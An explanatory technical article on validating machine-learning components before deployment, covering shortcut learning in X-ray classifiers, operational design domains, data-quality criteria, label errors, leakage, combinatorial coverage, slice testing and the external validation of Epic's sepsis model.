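# Finding design errors in AI components before deployment: validation, explainability and the limits of both

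## Design errors in learned components and the checks made before use

Validating an AI component means gathering evidence, before deployment, on whether it suits its intended use. The component consists of a trained model and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. It is part of a larger system, such as a car or a hospital's X-ray service. Much of validation is looking for design errors, which are flaws that come from the requirements, data, training or implementation.

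Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built a design error into neural networks. They trained the networks on 12,282 images to sort X-rays of children's hands into five classes of bone age. Before training, they pasted a hospital's tag, the letters "MGH", onto the images in the pre-puberty class. The tag has no clinical bearing on a child's age, but it predicted that class perfectly in the altered data, and the networks came to depend on it. To confirm this, they added the tag to untagged images that a network had not classified as pre-puberty and counted how many switched to that class. They accepted a network as dependent on the tag only if more than 85 percent switched.

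A shortcut is a feature, like the tag, that predicts the label in the collected data but has no sound connection to the task. This one was also a planted fault, a known design error that researchers put in to test whether a check would find it. The network produces a failure, a wrong output on a particular input, when the tag appears on a teenager's hand. A test set from the same altered collection has no such images, so accuracy would look excellent. Suppose also that the hospital with the tag treats almost nobody but young children. The fault would then be rare, since a tagged teenager might appear once in many thousands of images, and a test set of practical size would probably contain none.

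In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report an error that nobody had planted. Their chest X-rays came mainly from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

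The researchers then resampled the data to vary only the shortcut. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the network scored 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut, by setting the rates to 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, raised the internal score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

### Why a second copy does not help

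Safety engineers have long distinguished errors like these from failures caused by hardware wear. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. It defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. The distinction is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a safety mailing list, Morgan (2018) found the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. A learned shortcut is clearly systematic, since every copy of the model contains it from the first day of use.

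*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual vocabulary for how a flaw does harm. A fault, the cause of the harm, stays dormant until some input activates it. It then produces an error, defined as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. If the error reaches the component's output, the component fails. That failure is in turn a fault for the larger system that receives the output, where it can start the same chain.

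In the bone-age network, the fault is the learned link between the tag and the pre-puberty class. It is dormant on every image without a tag. When a tagged image of a sixteen-year-old's hand activates it, the values inside the network shift toward pre-puberty (the error) and the network outputs the wrong class (the failure). The hospital's records then contain a wrong bone age, which may do no harm if a doctor notices. What most engineers call a design error is a "development fault" in this scheme, not an "error".

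Redundancy works against hardware faults because separate pieces of hardware mostly fail independently. Avizienis and colleagues point out that identical channels can also cope with "elusive" development faults, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and requests, because a retry will often succeed. Identical channels do not cope with "solid" faults, which the same conditions activate every time. Design errors in a classifier with fixed weights that handles each image separately are closer to solid faults, because a second copy or a second attempt gives the same wrong answer.

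The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the textbook case of a design error. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and motion, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an unprotected conversion of a floating-point number to an integer failed, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any such exception. Both units stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket lost its guidance data, veered off course and broke up. The Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures", for which switching to a healthy backup makes sense.

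One remedy is to make the copies different. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes having models with different architectures or training data vote on the answer. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 program versions written by AI coding agents produced 429 cases of coincident failure, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That figure doesn't carry over to trained models, but they can also share failures. For example, two networks trained on the same tagged X-rays can both come to depend on the tag.

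### Examples in place of a specification

The Inquiry Board could open the Ariane code, find the conversion and see that it had no protection. A learned component contains no such line. In supervised training, developers pair each example input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

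Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output and the loss $\ell$ measures how far it is from the label. The formula has no term for bones, so if a link to the tag lowers the loss, training will tend to strengthen that link.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the component's specification, replacing the written one that a conventional component has. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs between the examples, developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between known cases should get an answer between theirs. An assessor also cannot trace a requirement to the part of the model that meets it. For example, nobody can identify which of the pneumonia network's 6,963,081 parameters implement "ignore the token in the corner". *Ensuring the Trustworthy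 Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), which covers aviation, concludes that a certification framework built on requirement-driven development is unsuitable for AI-based systems.

Developers can still write down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the component has to work. For the bone-age network, these might include the age range, the view of the hand and the types of X-ray machine. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also uses the ODD to guide how developers select, collect and prepare data. A condition missing from the ODD will therefore probably be missing from both the training and test sets.

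"Validation" has two meanings, which causes confusion. Machine-learning developers usually split their labelled data in three. Zech and colleagues used 70 percent of the patients at their two main hospitals for training, 10 percent to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and 20 percent for the final test. They call the 10 percent "tune" data and note that others commonly call it "validation" data. Medical device regulators use the word differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed the two meanings in its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*, the agency defines validation as confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. A high "validation accuracy" in the developers' sense is weak evidence of that, because the developers have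 already used the same data to pick the model. Stronger evidence requires held-out data, which are labelled examples kept from everyone who trains or tunes the model.

### Where design errors come from

Some errors exist before anyone collects data. The software in Ariane 5's inertial unit came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the Ariane partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Nobody then tested the unit on that trajectory, though the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the failure. Because a component can meet every written requirement and still do harm, Avizienis and colleagues judge a system's failure against its intended function and treat a bad specification as a fault.

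The data can have a gap, such as too few stop signs in fog or snow. Labels can be wrong, as when an annotator leaves out the box around a pedestrian, or they can follow different rules in different places. In the pneumonia study, a language-processing program labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the report only raised it as a possibility. NIH and Indiana applied stricter rules. A network can learn a shortcut without a mistake in any record, and it would learn the tag in the bone-age data even if every label were right.

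Leakage occurs when the same or closely related records appear in both training and test data. Two X-rays of one patient show the same ribs and scars, so a network can do well on one because it was trained on the other. Zech and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. Leakage mostly makes test results unreliable, but it also harms the component itself when an inflated score leads developers to choose the worse of two models.

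The training objective can be wrong even when the data are good. An average loss gives the same weight to a dangerous mistake as to a harmless one, and a model can lower the average by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The National Academies suggest cost-sensitive training, which gives more weight to the scenarios where errors do the most harm.

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Zech and colleagues chose a threshold for each test set that caught at least 95 percent of pneumonia cases. At that setting, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71 percent of the pneumonia-free images from those hospitals but only 23 percent of the pneumonia-free images from Indiana. Before a classifier is used at a new hospital, developers must set the threshold without knowing which of that hospital's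 images show pneumonia.

The last step is installation, when engineers may compress the trained model, convert it for other hardware or rewrite the code that resizes the images. Any of these steps can change the model's outputs. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, therefore separates training from implementation and adds a verification of the installed model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the FDA, in its draft, asks manufacturers to record which model version they tested and how it differs from the released one.

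### Which checks can reveal which errors

A check can reveal an error only if it relies on something that does not contain the same error. If the same careless annotators label the training and test data, the test labels will match the model's mistakes. For this reason, the National Academies want a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. The pairings of errors and checks below are based on how each check works, not on measured detection rates.

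| Design error | Review of requirements and data | Tests on held-out data | Search with altered or generated inputs | Formal verification (proof over a range of inputs) | Explanations of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing requirement | Yes: a second team's independent draft exposes omissions | Seldom: testers score against the same requirements | Sometimes: a simulated accident can show that a rule is missing | Seldom: a proof takes the stated property as given | Seldom: they describe the model, not its proper task |
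| Gap in the data | Yes: counts for each ODD condition show the holes | Only if the test set covers what training lacked | Yes: simulation can supply conditions nobody collected | Partly: a proof covers unseen inputs, within a narrow range | Seldom: the missing condition offers no input to explain |
| Wrong labels | Yes: a second annotator's disagreements stand out | Not if the test labels have the same mistakes | Seldom: altered copies inherit the wrong label | No: a stable output can be stably wrong | Sometimes: a ranking of influential training examples can turn one up |
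| Leakage between data sets | Yes: a search for shared patients or duplicates finds it | Only on fresh data, where the score drops | Seldom: leakage distorts the score, not one output | No: a proof uses no test set | Seldom: overlap leaves no clear mark on one output |
| Shortcut | Sometimes: tables of label against source show odd links | Only on data where the link is absent | Yes, if someone thinks of the right change, such as adding the tag | Seldom: someone must first name the irrelevant feature | Sometimes: an attribution can highlight a visible tag |
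| Wrong training objective | Yes: comparison with the hazard analysis shows ignored costs | Yes, by scenario; the overall average hides it | Sometimes: failures cluster in rare, costly scenarios | Sometimes: a counterexample breaks a critical property | Seldom: they leave out what a mistake costs |
| Badly chosen threshold | Sometimes: the recorded reasons may not fit the costs | Yes: testers count misses and false alarms at that setting | Sometimes: borderline inputs show how easily decisions flip | Seldom: the right setting depends on costs outside the model | No: they account for the score, before the cut |
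| Installed model differs from trained model | Sometimes: version records show an untested change | Yes, if testers run the installed version | Yes: the same inputs to both versions bring out differences | Only if the proof covers the installed arithmetic | Only if analysts examine the installed version |

Testing a model on data from another hospital is much more likely to expose shortcuts than testing it on more data from the same one. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a second collection. But a shortcut that works at many hospitals can pass this test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays with that diagnosis often show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals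 but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

Developers bring the results of such checks together in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety.

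## Writing the requirements and checking the data

Developers can look for design errors before they have a model to test. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AMLAS, a process for building safety cases, with a detector that finds traffic signs in video from a self-driving car. The example is invented, but its numbers are specific enough to examine.

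### From a hazard to a number

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters a junction at speed and hits something. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They then divide that number by the number of stop signs the car will pass in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. For example, if they accept one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passes 200 signs in that distance, the acceptable probability is 0.5 percent.

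The detector gets many chances at each sign, because it processes every video frame and a separate decision component combines the results. Engineers therefore work out how many frames must show the sign, and from how far away, given the car's top speed and its worst braking. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three limits:

- The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
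- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1 percent in each frame, since sudden stops cause rear-end collisions.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

The first limit could apply to each sign separately or to all frames pooled together. In the first case, a car approaching at 50 km/h has the sign in range for just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames per second, and the detector may miss the sign in about eight of them. In the second case, a detector could meet the limit while missing one sign in twenty completely. Design errors tend to make the detector miss whole signs, because whatever hides a sign in one frame, such as graffiti, is usually still there in the next. At 30 frames per second, the second limit allows up to 18 false stop signs a minute, which is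 tolerable only if the decision component waits for the same detection in several frames. Even then, an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may fool the detector in frame after frame.

Developers then restate the limits as metrics they can compute from labelled images. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision (mAP), a common score for object detectors. It combines precision, the share of reported signs that are real, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by a large enough amount. The requirement becomes an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

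A single mAP threshold of 0.90 now replaces three limits, and two detectors with the same mAP can miss different numbers of signs. To justify the threshold, developers need to show that any detector that reaches it also meets all three limits. Paterson and colleagues describe the reverse check, that a box bad enough to break the mAP requirement should also break the 1.2-metre limit. That would only show that the threshold isn't needlessly strict. They do list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

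The mAP must also hold up as six features vary. Rain and fog each have four levels, and glare is either absent or comes from one of three angles. Ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to the sign each have three levels.

The team can check all these requirements without a trained model. Domain experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector exactly meets them and watch for accidents. A simulation could expose the problem with pooling frames, but only if the engineers program the misses to come in long runs instead of at random.

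### Writing down the operating conditions

The six features are a small part of an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sets out a fuller format and applies it to a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. The system uses neural networks to compress a very large table of precalculated advice. One network handles climbs and descents, and another handles turns. Each row of the ODD describes one attribute, and these are some of the rows for the vertical network:

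| Attribute | Allowed values | Distribution | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of intruding aircraft | Airplane | Constant | Radio broadcast from the intruder |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Blank | Radio broadcast from the intruder |
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Blank | Blank |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 s | Blank | Blank |
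| Pilot's reaction time | 0 s | Constant | Blank |
| GPS inaccuracy | None | Constant | GPS |

The system works between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical network needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The range of that difference follows from other rows. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically, each at 5,000 feet per minute, close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, so a wider gap poses no danger within that time.

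An ODD with too few attributes can let unsuitable data into the training set. An earlier ODD for the horizontal task had six attributes, compared with 16 in the DLR framework. The earlier ODD did not include the type of aircraft, so encounters with helicopters could have entered the training data. It also omitted how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, even though this affects which advice is best.

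The longer ODD has weak points too. DLR set the pilot's reaction time to zero, as previous research had done, but real pilots take time to react and need earlier warnings. A dataset built on that assumption could pass every check against this ODD and still teach the network to warn too late. The format also cannot make one range depend on another. If one set of flight rules permits a narrower range of speeds, the table can still only give the widest range that any of the rules allow.

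The blank distributions are a bigger problem. EASA requires a distribution for each attribute, but DLR filled in only those for constants, because the others depend on data that nobody had collected. If developers later copy the distributions from the data they collect, the data will match the ODD perfectly, whatever they collected.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the ODD itself from data by constructing a region around sampled points. Experts then don't have to think of every range, but the region reflects the conditions in which the data were recorded, which may differ from those in which the system will operate. The DLR framework uses existing datasets only to suggest attributes that the experts missed.

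### Four criteria for the data

Once the team has written down the conditions and requirements, it can compare the data with them. Paterson and colleagues use four criteria for this, which also appear in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues.

Relevance is how well the data represent the place and the equipment in which the component will work. The sign detector was for UK roads, but the images came from Germany and included signs that the UK does not use. The remedy was to find and remove those signs, but this leaves other differences in place. Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs will mostly appear on the opposite side of the image from those in the UK. A check of sign types would not reveal that a detector had learned to rely on a sign's position in the image.

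Data is complete when it covers the listed conditions. The team required images for every viable combination of the six features, found too few with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. There are now enough images, but someone still has to show that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does. In a medical example from Picardi and colleagues, the data must include scans from all four models of MRI machine in UK hospitals.

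Balance means having enough examples of each class. The team wanted equal numbers of every sign in the UK's Highway Code but had too few of the signs that warn of particular animals, so it merged those into one class. It also discarded surplus speed-limit signs. After the merger, the component can no longer report which animal a sign warns of, so safety engineers should confirm that the car needs the same response to all of the merged signs. A class can also have enough examples overall but too few of a particular kind. Picardi and colleagues mention pedestrians pushing bicycles, who had caused earlier failures but would not be counted separately from other pedestrians.

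Accuracy covers errors in recording, processing and labelling. The team required each box to contain the whole stop sign, even when part of the sign was hidden. They trained the annotators and checked a random sample of their work. In the example, the team reports no errors from this check, although real datasets contain many.

### Counting combinations

The six features of the sign detector have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Ten conditions with four levels each would have $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 combinations, and few teams could collect images for all of them.

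Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow at 30°C, and developers can drop these. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) also merges related conditions, for example the type and intensity of precipitation. For what remains, a common compromise is to cover every small group of conditions instead of every full combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the $t$-way coverage of a dataset $D$ as a proportion:

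$$\text{coverage}_t(D) = \frac{\text{valid } t\text{-way combinations that appear in } D}{\text{all valid } t\text{-way combinations}}$$

Pairwise coverage is the case $t = 2$. Ten four-level conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 in total. A single image covers 45 of these combinations, so a few well-chosen images can cover them all. Colbourn (2013) gives an array of 26 tests that covers every pair for 15 four-level conditions. Deleting five of its columns leaves 26 tests that do the same for ten.

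These 26 tests miss at least 59 percent of the three-way combinations of conditions, such as heavy rain with low sun and a damaged sign. The ten conditions have 7,680 such combinations, and each test covers 120 of them, so 26 tests cover at most 3,120.

The case for accepting such gaps comes from conventional software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, the institute's studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors triggered most failures, and six or fewer triggered all or nearly all. NIST therefore considers pairwise testing insufficient and suggests covering four- to six-way combinations. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) argues that the approach suits neural networks, because training data or network structure may make them sensitive to particular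 combinations of object properties. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that testing combinations of up to six factors is enough for a neural network.

The guarantee is also weaker for images than for software settings. If a program fails whenever altitude is zero and volume is low, one test with those values will find the fault. But "heavy rain with low sun" describes countless different images, and a detector may succeed on the one in the dataset and fail on many others. Covering a combination therefore provides some evidence about it, but it can be very little.

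Coverage also doesn't measure how common each condition is. EASA wants test data to be both complete and representative, where representative means following the distribution in the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that most existing work deals only with completeness. The two aims conflict in a single small dataset, since a set with as much heavy fog as clear weather does not resemble ordinary driving.

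### Looking for wrong labels

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four public image collections that developers use to train and compare detectors. Annotators marked objects in several rounds, each adding what earlier rounds had missed. Others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people judged the class of each one. Experts then searched a sample of the images for objects without a box. The original labels of KITTI, a collection of street scenes, lacked an estimated 41.5 percent of the visible objects, compared with 11.6 percent for the new labels. For Cityscapes, another street collection, the estimates were 11.1 and 3.8 percent.

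The KITTI figure overstates the original annotators' errors, because they deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators, the missing boxes amounted to 2.4 percent of KITTI's original labels and 3.6 percent of Cityscapes'. Wrong classes were rarer, at 1.2 percent or less in all four collections under the same conditions.

The way a team samples labels for review affects which errors it can find. A reviewer who checks a random sample of labelled boxes can find wrong classes and badly placed boxes, but not a stop sign that has no box. Finding missing boxes requires searching whole images, which takes much longer.

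Missing labels can also make the wrong model look best. On KITTI's original labels, RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI, had an average precision of 78.5, against 29.2 for the general-purpose Grounding DINO. On the new labels, RT-DETR scored 27.3 and Grounding DINO 39.4. RT-DETR had probably learned to ignore the kinds of objects the annotators had left unlabelled. The models' ranking changed less on the other datasets.

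Software can shorten the search by listing places where a detector reports an object and the labels show none. Reviewing the entire list finds nearly every error, but at most about 2 percent of the entries are real errors. Penquitt and colleagues got the best results by ranking the list by the detector's confidence. At the best cutoff for KITTI, this ranking caught 62 percent of the errors, and 57 percent of the flagged places were real errors. For Cityscapes, the figures were 44 and 28 percent. Three purpose-built methods did worse, although earlier tests with artificial errors had been encouraging. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best methods missed up to 66 percent of the errors.

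### Looking for leakage

Correct labels are little help if the test data repeat the training data. Neighbouring frames in video from a car are nearly identical, so if developers divide the frames at random, the same stop sign in the same light will appear in both the training and test sets. They can prevent this by assigning each drive or stretch of road entirely to one set.

Programs can easily find exact copies, yet they persist in well-known datasets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series datasets, and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. In 17 of these, at least one test series was identical to a training series, and in one dataset such copies made up 37 percent of the test set. In the other 24, the split mishandled recordings from the same source. For 65 datasets, the archive lacked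 the information needed to check whether sources were separate, so developers who want to run this check later must record the patient, vehicle or location from the start. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between training and test data in every collection it analysed. Shared images usually raise the score, but can lower it when the two copies have different labels.

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of research that uses machine learning, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another in 39 of 50 papers in radiology. These numbers don't give the overall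 rate of leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found some.

The survey uses "leakage" broadly, to include test sets that do not match the population a paper makes claims about and models that use information they should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer. The term also covers processing training and test data together, for instance when filling in missing values. Several papers had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

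Developers can also leak test data by using it to make choices about the model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect across 2,047 datasets. Using test scores to choose among model configurations raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best result from several random starting points raised it by 0.045. Using test data to decide when to stop training raised it by only 0.008. A search for duplicates would not find these leaks, because the training and test records are separate. Picardi and colleagues instead have a separate assurance team collect a further dataset, which the developers do not see until the model is final.

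### Conditions nobody listed

All the coverage checks start from a list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. In the DLR framework, an attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers are supposed to confirm this. To find missing attributes, they can trace the signal from the outside world to the sensor and list everything that could alter it on the way.

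Hazard lists also have gaps. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its deployment revealed a hazard that had been missed during design, in which the system correctly identified a cancer but marked too little of the tissue. That output would meet a requirement that covered only missed cancers and false alarms.

In the bone-age data, counts by age, view of the hand and type of X-ray machine could all have looked fine, because no column would have recorded whether an image had a hospital tag. A column for the hospital would have helped, since it is easy to record and can stand in for features that nobody thought to list. In the pneumonia data, a small table of diagnosis by hospital would have shown the gap between the two sources, but not whether a network would rely on it.

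## Testing on held-out data

After training, developers can run the model on the held-out data and count the failures. If it fails on $k$ of $n$ examples, then $k/n$ estimates its failure rate on everything that comes from the same source $P$ as those examples:

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x) \text{ is wrong, given the label } y\right]$$

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the held-out test result to a contract about the model's average performance on future data from $P$. The contract does not cover performance on any particular kind of input, or on data from any other distribution.

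The estimate from held-out data applies to operation under two conditions. First, the test examples must have the same mix as the inputs the component will process in use. Test data from summer drives gives a poor estimate of winter failures, and the National Academies note that models trained on images from specific MRI scanners lose accuracy on other machines. Second, the test data must not have influenced the model, so there can be no leakage.

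### A 30 percent failure rate inside a 1 percent average

Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 10,000 test images, or 1 percent. Fifty of the images show heavy rain, and the detector fails on 15 of those, or 30 percent. It fails on 85 of the other 9,950, or 0.85 percent. The heavy-rain images are a slice, a subset of the test data that shares a condition. This slice is too small to have much effect on the overall failure rate, which would be only 1.35 percent even if the detector failed on all 50 rain images.

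The 1 percent figure also depends on the weather in the test set. If the car drives in heavy rain 10 percent of the time, its expected failure rate is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 0.85%, or about 3.8 percent.

Fifty images are few, so the true failure rate in heavy rain could be well above or below 30 percent. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. With $\hat p = k/n$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

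Setting $z$ to 1.96 gives 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the team repeated the test many times with new images, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 15 failures in 50, the formula gives (0.338 ± 0.133) / 1.077, or 19.1 to 43.8 percent. For the whole test set, it gives 0.82 to 1.21 percent. The rain images clearly show that the detector does much worse in heavy rain, but not how much worse. The team would need about 320 rain images to narrow the range to about five percentage points either side of 30 percent.

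The simpler formula in most textbooks, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small slices. With one failure in 50 images, it gives a range from −1.9 to 5.9 percent, while Wilson's formula gives 0.4 to 10.5 percent.

Both formulas treat the images as independent. If all 50 came from one storm on one stretch of road, they would be closer to a single observation, and the interval would be far too narrow. Developers can allow for this by resampling whole drives instead of single images when they compute the interval. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a study of speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) similarly resampled speakers instead of single recordings. This changed the width of their intervals by 4 percent or less, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 speakers. The change would be much larger for video from a car, which has thousands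 of frames per drive.

Several design errors could explain a poor result on a slice. The training data may have included too few rainy images, or the detector may rely on a colour that rain washes out. Even people may be unable to see the signs in those 15 images, in which case the mistake was to include such weather in the ODD. Asking people to find the signs in the same images would help to tell these cases apart.

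### Choosing slices without raising false alarms

Developers can slice a test set only by attributes that someone has recorded. The ODD supplies many of these, and the hazard analysis shows which deserve the most images, such as stop signs at fast junctions. It is also useful to slice by the hospital, camera or machine that the data came from. Combinations of attributes also need testing, because a detector may cope with rain and with darkness but not with rain at night. They are harder to cover, because 10,000 images spread over the sign detector's 1,728 combinations average fewer than six each. The team has to choose the combinations that matter, collect extra images for the rare ones, and give those images less weight when it computes the overall rate.

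Testing many slices produces false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent everywhere. About 1.4 percent of 50-image slices will still contain three or more failures, an observed rate of at least 6 percent. Among 100 separate slices of that size, there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one looks this bad. A team that reported only the worst slice would seem to have found a design error.

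The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of slices. With 100 slices and the usual threshold of 0.05, a slice is flagged only if chance would produce a result at least that bad less than 0.05 percent of the time. Three failures in 50 no longer meet the threshold, but the 15 failures in heavy rain do, since the probability of that many at a true failure rate of 1 percent is below one in a quadrillion. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Ginjala and colleagues used, is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices.

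D'Amour and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that classifies skin conditions. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values of some weights, and the copies' accuracy varied more on certain skin types than overall. To see whether small samples explained this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and remeasured the variation. Accuracy on random groups of the same size often varied as much as on skin type II (p = 0.29) but seldom as much as on type IV (p = 0.03). The type IV result would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for the four types tested, and they present it as exploratory.

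Strict corrections also hide real errors, and in a safety-critical component a missed error can kill someone. For such components, it is better to test every suspicious slice again on new images, since a false alarm will usually disappear.

### The Epic sepsis model at another hospital

All these slices come from the developers' own collection, with its particular equipment and labelling habits. External validation tests a model on data from another organisation. A well-known case involves a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It computed a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Epic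 developed the model on data from three health care organisations. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model at their own medical centre, which was not one of the three. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended.

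| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The AUC was 0.63, with a 95 percent interval of 0.62 to 0.64. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and 88 percent of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. In 183 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have helped. That is one such patient for every 38 stays flagged.

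Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because it used a different definition. Held-out data from the original three organisations, labelled the same way, could not have exposed this problem.

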